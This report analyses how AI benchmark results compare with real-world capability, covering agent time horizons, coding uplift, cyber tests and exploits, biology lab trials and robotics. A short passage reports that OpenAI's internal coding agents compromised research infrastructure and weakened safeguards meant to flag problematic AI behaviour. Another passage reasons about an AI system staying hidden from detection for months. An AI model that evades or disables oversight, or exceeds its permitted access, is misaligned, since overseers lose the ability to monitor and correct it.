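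Anthropic's agents might still do better than OpenAI's at real work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and rises when staff delegate more. It can't be converted into a time horizon. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would be needed to tell whose agents do better.

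The objection that could shrink the ratio most is that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR can discard broken tasks, and most of its tasks have been completed by at least one person. But an employee can ask an agent for something that the available data or permissions don't allow. If 30% of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 70% and would have no 80% horizon. Leaving those tasks out of the October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 78. The same correction would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about seven and the lag from 20 months to 11.

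The two horizons may also measure task length differently. METR's contractors are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take a METR contractor six hours. A threefold difference would remove another six months of lag, leaving about five months.

The 30% share of impossible tasks and the threefold difference between the clocks are both generous guesses, since nobody has published either figure. Forecasts that treat METR's horizon as a measure of unaided research work are probably about a year too early, or nearly two years if neither correction applies.

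### Work that passes the tests

Part of the remaining gap comes from how testers decide that a task is finished. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, lists a finding that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not make it into the project's main code. Maintainers also want readable code that fits with the rest of the program.

Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports results from a test called Agents' Last Exam, which show the effect of requiring complete work. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, completing 56 of the 122 tasks (45.9%), while its score, a looser measure, was 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were within four tasks of it, too close to rank the three with any confidence. Astra passed 52 tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 37, so pass rates on this kind of work are rising quickly too.

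Some of the evidence people quote about real work comes from tests. Stanford's annual AI Index found that agents fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, but VentureBeat reported this under a headline about "production attempts". OpenAI's agents failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. A forecaster who assumes a one-in-three failure rate for such work will therefore expect reliable agents too early.

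### Faster coding, and slightly more software

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities of every kind arrive sooner, so forecasters also need to know how much agents help the people who use them. A randomized trial by METR found that early-2025 AI models slowed experienced open-source developers down. By February 2026, METR's newer data suggested that recent models speed developers up. Within a year, a forecaster who assumed the slowdown would last would have been predicting dangerous capabilities too late.

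METR now considers that trial design unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, the trial will show no benefit. The true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time a task takes from start to finish no longer measures the effort that went into it.

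Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid the selection problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, which is a large gain from a change of model within the same year. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the task is of the sort that AI already does best, because a program can measure a script's running time.

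OpenAI asked 101 people how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the staff with agents produce as much as the full team without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The real figure may be lower, because teams also depend on computing power, and a smaller team would have more of it per person. The gap between this estimate and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rest on self-reports, though differences in the questions may explain some of it.

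Agent activity is an even weaker guide. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, yet interviewees there complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents went from carrying out people's ideas to contributing some of their own within one or two model releases.

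Outside the AI companies, more code has led to only slightly more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A simple formula shows how both can be true. If a share f of the work is coding, and AI makes coding s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The two results are consistent if coding was 36% of the work behind a release (f = 0.36) and nothing else got faster. A 180% rise in coding speed (s = 2.8) would then give an overall speed-up of 1.3. With the same share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

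The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern. Narayanan notes that companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers. Agents can do any task that people understand well enough to specify, but the work between those tasks is hard to write down, so humans still do it and limit the overall pace. On this view, forecasts that go directly from automated tasks to an explosion in AI capabilities are much too early.

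The argument is persuasive for ordinary software, where customers, reviewers and managers take time. In AI research, the remaining human share may shrink faster, because companies are training models on that work and, according to the interviewees, it has started to include coming up with ideas. The speedup given by the formula also rises sharply as f approaches 1. If coding agents could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would go more than five times as fast.

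### When one success is enough

A company that delegates a day's work needs the result to be right nearly every time, or it has to pay somebody to check it. But some attackers need only one success in many attempts. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in three independent attempts and 88% in five. Repeated runs at the same task usually end the same way, so an attacker would gain less from trying one target five times than from trying five different targets.

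In these records, the date when AI can take over a task therefore depends on how often the user needs it to succeed. Someone content with one success in three could have handed over tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's figures, someone who needs four successes in five has to wait for the horizon to grow about 20-fold. That takes a year and a half if it doubles every four months, and nearly two years if it doubles every five. These figures come from research tasks, so they don't date any particular attack, but a forecaster who used the 80% horizon for both users would be late by about that much for an attacker who accepts one success in three.

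Attackers also avoid some of the delays in ordinary work, since an attack tool may need to work only once, while a software release has to pass review and keep working for years. The slow growth in releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found is therefore weak evidence that harmful uses of code will be slow to arrive.

This advantage exists only when failed attempts do the attacker little harm and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. An AI system that tried to operate undetected for months would have to avoid every serious mistake. If it had a 95% chance of staying hidden each week, it would have about a 26% chance of staying hidden for half a year. Unreliability delays that kind of harm at least as much as it delays useful work, since nobody would be correcting the system's mistakes.

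Agents can also do damage while they are still unreliable at their jobs. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In an October incident report, the company said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. That same month, agents still failed or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. A forecaster who expected such incidents only after agents could do long tasks reliably would have expected them too late.

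## Cyberattack tests and real attacks

In 2025 and 2026, models became skilled at cyberattack well before the trend implied they would, but the mass attacks that many people feared had not come by late October 2026. This record doesn't support the idea that forecasts go wrong mainly because written tests leave out physical and social skills. A model in a cybersecurity test does much the same things as a real attacker, who breaks into a computer by reading code, writing code and typing commands. If that idea were right, forecasts of cyberattack should be the most accurate.

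### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small program or deciphers a file to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 puzzles, ranks their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024. By autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the puzzles that Anthropic was able to run.

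The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on its own hacking puzzles. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

BountyBench is closer to real work because it contains about 40 real flaws from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay people who report weaknesses in their software. Depending on the task, the agent has to find, exploit or repair a flaw. In 2025 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, found 12.5% of the flaws. The rewards give each task a dollar value, but Murray and colleagues found that these values didn't always match the tasks' difficulty.

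Simulated networks test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, beginning after the attacker has gained access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

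Puzzle scores would have been a poor guide to these results. A forecaster who treated the 32 steps as 32 expert puzzles, and gave Mythos Preview a 73% chance on each, would have put its chance of completing all of them at about one in 24,000. It completed all 32 in six of ten attempts, which implies a success rate of about 98% per step. Most of the steps are probably easier than an expert puzzle, and an agent can often retry a step that fails.

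The test networks are easier to attack than real ones in that they have no active defenders and AISI doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts. Yet only months after AISI's results, OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" threshold, which concerns well-defended systems. Given how the tests differ from real attacks, a cautious reader might have expected that to take years.

### A trend that gave dates too late

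AISI also measures time horizons on a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task to keep results comparable over the years. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's data on software tasks. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

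The table shows when a forecaster who started from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon in September 2025 would have expected that level. Five doublings bring the time horizon to about eight and a half hours.

| Doubling time | Forecast date for 8.5 hours | Error, if models got there in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | January 2029 | More than two and a half years late |
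| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | September 2027 | About 16 months late |

Six long tasks are a small sample, and Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon may be shorter than eight hours. But even if it is only about two hours, the two forecasts were roughly 16 and 6 months late.

The token limit makes models look less capable than they are. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks and thought that more would have helped, especially for recent models. Without the limit, models succeed so often on the shorter tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, so forecasts based on the limited test will tend to give too late a date for when a well-funded group will have a given capability. AISI doesn't know whether the two models' results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

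### From a score to a chance of success

None of these scores gives the damage that an attacker could do. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate it for nine types of attack. For each, they combined the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the cost to the victim. One scenario is ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at small firms. Without useful AI, their rough estimate is

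10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps. One step is initial access, in which the group enters the firm's network through a weakness in its website. The researchers put the chance that this step succeeds without AI at 60%, based on published data and a security expert's review.

To estimate how much AI adds, the researchers began with BountyBench. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best agent had found flaws in five of them, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would bring the total to 120. The agent had completed only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

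They then asked five simulated experts how likely a group would be to gain initial access if it had an AI that could do those tasks. Each expert was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as a particular kind of security professional. The experts answered again for an AI that could do even the hardest task chosen from the benchmark.

| AI available to the group | Chance of initial access | 90% range | Chance of completing all nine steps |
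|---|---|---|---|
| None of any use | 60% | 25% to 90% | 6% |
| Best of 2025 | 66% | 18% to 93% | 11% |
| Able to do the hardest tasks | 77% | 25% to 92% | 14% |

The last column multiplies the most likely values for the nine steps, a cruder method than the paper's own simulation. The result suggests that an AI with near-perfect benchmark scores would roughly double a group's chance of success. But the ranges are too wide to tell from this step alone whether AI has a large effect or none.

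Nine human experts also assessed this scenario. Their probability estimates differed from the simulated experts' by at most 15%, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Because these differences multiply, the human experts predicted an increase in total damage that was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

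They also acknowledge having no benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker money or access. They used Cybench's cryptography puzzles as a stand-in for the ransom negotiation. This gap is serious because, of the attacks studied, 2025 models added most to the estimated damage from email fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts predicted that AI would help with researching victims and writing convincing messages, skills that neither benchmark tests.

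The model also misses some of the effect of new flaws. Its estimate for initial access assumes that the group has already found a firm with a vulnerable website. If AI finds a flaw in software that millions of sites use, many more firms become vulnerable at once, but the 60% estimate could stay the same.

### New flaws in old software

Models did find such flaws in 2026. In July the security company Searchlight Cyber announced one in the core of WordPress, software that runs hundreds of millions of websites. It was the first of its kind there in almost a decade. The company says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found it in about ten hours, using about $25 of computing power. That figure excludes the skilled work of the researcher, Adam Kues, who adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

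About a year earlier, the best agent tested on BountyBench found only an eighth of the benchmark's flaws, all of which people had already found. A forecaster who took that score at face value would have expected agents to start finding flaws in major software cheaply much later than they did.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a result beyond the scale of such tests. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The scheme had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. In Anthropic's published Cybench results, a puzzle counts as hard if the fastest human team needed more than 90 minutes to solve it. A forecaster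 couldn't have used even a perfect score on such puzzles to predict when a model would find a weakness that specialists had missed.

In October, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a few of PHP's maintainers had known of the problem for two years. The case is therefore weaker evidence of superhuman skill than the HAWK result, and AI may have contributed more persistence than insight.

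### How soon misuse followed

Attackers used the WordPress flaw less than two days after the fix came out, and code for exploiting it was public within hours. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* confirms that attackers were installing lasting back doors on real servers. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw within days of an AI model discovering it. These attackers may not have used AI themselves, since anyone could copy the public code.

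More direct evidence came in May 2026, when Google reported the first case of real attackers using an AI-written exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google warned the software's maker and stopped the attack before it spread, according to Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*. Google's report came about 13 months after models first completed AISI's expert puzzles. The true lag may be shorter, because investigators can discover an attack long after it starts and can't always tell whether AI wrote the code.

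Attacks on the PHP flaws spread more slowly than attacks on the WordPress one. Details leaked a day before the fixes were released on October 21, according to The Hacker News, and Amazon later found attempts to exploit the flaws from October 17. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, experts told Greig (2026) that most of the public attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

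Some attacks succeeded within days. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed exploitation on October 26, although the feared mass attacks had not followed. Three days later, one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that another firm described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into servers linked to the US government. The PHP flaw had not given those attackers full control of the targeted firewall, so they combined it with a second flaw and wrote a version of the attack for that firewall.

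### What else an attacker needs

A benchmark task ends when the exploit works, but a criminal still has to make money from it. The human experts in Murray and colleagues' study argued that the hardest barrier to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. LockBit, a ransomware gang, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. A gang also needs a reputation for keeping its word, because victims have to believe it will. More attacks bring more police attention, and a small firm can pay only a limited amount, however skilled the attacker is. AI that writes better exploits removes none of these limits, so a forecast that treats a high score as the start of mass harm will predict that harm too early.

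Models could first complete expert puzzles in April 2025. A forecast that AI-driven mass attacks would begin then was at least 18 months early as of late October 2026. It is hard to establish how early that forecast was, because the mass harm hasn't happened.

Defenders also affect the date. They can use the same models to find flaws first, as they did with WordPress and PHP, but a fix protects only those who install it. Alspach points out that how quickly an organization can respond may depend on its size. Small firms, which are the targets in the ransomware scenario, are therefore likely to stay exposed for longer. A defensive scramble also causes disruption. Japanese banks went offline during the PHP alarm, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

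Restricting access to the strongest models probably delays misuse by months rather than years. In 2025, AISI found that models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and a later comparison showed a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the gap doesn't predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview.

The delay also depends on who is attacking. A criminal who wants to hit thousands of sites needs an exploit that works nearly everywhere without adjustment, and the PHP flaws didn't provide one. The group that broke into the US-linked servers needed an exploit for only one product and had the skill to adapt it. It broke in within eight days of the fixes, so a forecast that allowed a year or more between a model's discovery of a flaw and serious harm would have predicted the harm to that group's targets far too late.

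## Trials in biology laboratories and tests of robots

An AI model can break into a network using only code, but growing a virus or driving a car also requires a person or machine to handle physical objects. A model can contribute by instructing the person or controlling the machine. Instructing a person depends on whether they can turn advice into skilled work, while controlling a machine depends on sensing and movement, so evidence about one is little help in forecasting the other.

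### What a written virology test measures

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down or teach because they come from experience or muscle memory. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort these skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it, weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure correctly, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that people who rely on inexperience to prevent misuse wrongly treat all these skills as one high barrier.

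The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, covers tacit knowledge that experts could write down but usually haven't. Virologists wrote its questions about practical laboratory problems. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

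The experts averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, which was better than 94% of the experts. The later record on TakeoverBench, 48% by Claude Opus 4.5, was only slightly higher.

The scoring rule may make the difference between o3 and the experts look larger than it is. Suppose every question has eight statements. Somebody who judges each statement correctly 83% of the time gets all eight right on about 23% of the questions. Raising that accuracy to 90% nearly doubles the score, to 43%.

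The test measures the quality of advice on hard, specialized problems, not laboratory skill. A model that can't handle laboratory equipment scores 44%, while virologists who can do laboratory work averaged 22%. The advice could be valuable to a person who already knows the techniques, but a novice may not recognize the problem or understand the answer.

An exam question also identifies the problem for the model. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) removed that help in *LabBench*. They gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what the laboratory should do next. Biologists checked every task, and the researchers graded the answers against the laboratory's own decisions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough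 to show that they had the necessary knowledge. A model that does well on exam questions may therefore do much worse when nobody has picked out the important facts for it.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out a related weakness in tests based on published figures. Scientists choose clear images for their papers, but everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI therefore built a test of 100 routine tasks from raw data. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide information about the newest models, whose recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

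### Novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much AI helps novices answer written questions. They gave questions from eight benchmarks, including the virology test, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so even on written questions the novices did not make full use of the models.

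Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls the trial the largest and longest of its kind.

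The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. Their tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

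| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Grew human cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and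 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the result was also well below what most forecasters had expected.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that researchers should design safety trials to detect a fivefold uplift with at least 95% reliability, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. A fivefold uplift is far above the range that Hong and colleagues found.

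Completion rates also leave out some of the help that people got from AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and grew cells about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might have finished, in which case the completion rates understate how much AI could help people given more time.

The participants' habits help explain why high scores on written tests mattered so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, or any other resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells, and the group's confidence in AI fell over the eight weeks. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is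 speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells within eight weeks. This supports Jia and colleagues, since inexperience was a low barrier to that skill. But about 93% of the same group failed to complete the core sequence even though Active Site had supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which counts against Jia and colleagues.

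### Wrong advice and newer models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on parts of the work that people can do entirely on a computer, so lack of manual skill was not the only reason that novices failed.

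In the AI group, only 12 people completed the DNA assembly task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis counted 56 people who requested the right materials, which implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56) and made most of the failures seem to come from poor technique. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials.

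Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If all of them had had a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If nothing else changed, the share completing all three core tasks might also have doubled, from about 5% to about 11%, which would still leave nearly nine in ten novices unable to finish all three. These rough estimates are probably too high, because the people who ended up with a good plan in 2025 may also have been more careful workers.

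Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their findings are good evidence that the models' advice has improved, but not yet good evidence that novices get more done with it.

The trial's models were already old when the results came out in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly.

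METR's trial with software developers, whose result newer data reversed within a year, is a reason not to extrapolate from a single trial.

Models outperformed most experts on the virology test in April 2025, but gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory by late August. Their ability to help novices with laboratory work therefore lagged behind their test performance by at least four months. The trial sets no upper limit on this lag, and only a repeat with newer models could show whether it ended in 2026. Forecasts were too early if they took the virology score as evidence that models could already give novices this help, though assuming that 2025's success rates still hold could make a forecast too late.

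### Why developers acted before the results

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse before the trial had finished, Anthropic in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. Both called this a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

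Written tests were part of the reason for the stricter protections. METR explains that as long as models did worse than experts on biology questions, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger. Once models did better than experts, companies could no longer use the scores this way, although the scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous either. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the stricter protections to models' performance on such evaluations.

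Anthropic also had evidence from a planning exercise about acquiring biological weapons, in which participants did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. These figures appear in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and colleagues say that such trials contributed to the stricter safety level for Opus 4. In 2024, two controlled studies of older models, one of them with 30 experts using Claude 3, had found no significant benefit, but those results were a poor guide to how much newer models would help about a year later.

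The ratio of 2.53 is within the range that Active Site's trial could not rule out, so the two results don't contradict each other. They also measure different things, because a person can write a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small was unlikely to detect any. For example, if four of the eight had AI, the work was as hard as Active Site's core sequence, and AI doubled the chance of success from 6.6% to 13.2%, all four would still fail 57% of the time. In another trial, with ten people, the results leaned toward AI, but that trial was also too small to be conclusive.

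The companies' decisions look early if they are treated as forecasts that novices would soon be able to do dangerous laboratory work. But a company that waited for Active Site's results would have gone without the extra safeguards for nine months after the release of Opus 4, and the results would have covered models that were already out of date. METR's author recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because the filters take months to develop, and they improve with use.

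### People who already have the skills

The companies' thresholds also concern people with more training than Active Site's participants. Anthropic's, for example, is about people with basic technical training, whereas the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. People with those skills mainly need help with planning and with problems that the manuals don't cover. The virology test covers such problems, so its scores are probably a better guide to what AI can do for trained people than for novices, and the lag between high scores and practical help is probably shorter for trained people.

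The evidence on trained people comes mostly from planning exercises. In one that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would have stopped them from working. Two years earlier, Anthropic's exercise with 30 experts had found no significant benefit from AI, so the benefit to experts in these exercises has grown from undetectable to large.

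Laboratory trials with experts will be harder to run than trials with novices. A METR author explains that researchers can easily judge whether a novice has completed an established procedure, but they have no agreed measure of success for new research. Experts are also harder to recruit, and work with possible dangerous uses needs closer supervision. Reflection AI has run only a small planning trial, and its laboratory trials are at an early stage. For some time, forecasters may therefore have to estimate the effect on trained people without measuring it directly.

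### Claude and the robot dog

An AI that controls a machine doesn't need a person to do the physical work. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Only that team got close to making the robot fetch the ball autonomously. Because the test compared just two teams, some of the difference may have come from the team members rather than from Claude. The team used Claude Opus 4.1, which couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

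*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second round in June 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The table gives the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
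| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Under 10 minutes |

In ten months, Claude went from failing at the first step to working about 19 times as fast as the better of the two human teams. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. If someone had seen Opus 4.1 fail in August 2025 and concluded that models were years away from programming a robot unaided, their forecast would have been much too late.

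But these tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the robot's camera and writing code to detect the ball. Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot fetch. It moved the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly. People using a handheld controller learned to push the ball with some practice, by watching where it went and adjusting the next push. Programming the robot to fetch on its own was harder. The volunteers had also failed at that, though a colleague with more robotics experience succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software.

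The lag in the experiment therefore depended on the task. Models needed less than a year to go from helping people program an ordinary robot to programming it alone, but by June 2026 they had not caught up with people in controlling its movements precisely. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved the lowest level of control, such as working out how each motor should move.

The 60-fold gap between METR's time horizons for software and for making coffee suggests a similar divide. The gap is about six doublings, or two years if both horizons double every four months. But nobody has shown that robots improve that fast. If their time horizon doubles once a year, the same gap would take about six years to close.

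### Self-driving cars and automated laboratories

Driving is the physical skill with the longest public record, and progress in it has had little to do with exam scores. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. MMLU had come out the month before, and the best language model scored 44% on it. The first model to reach 90% was Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. A forecast that driverless taxis would arrive once AI could pass undergraduate exams would have been a little over three years late.

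By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

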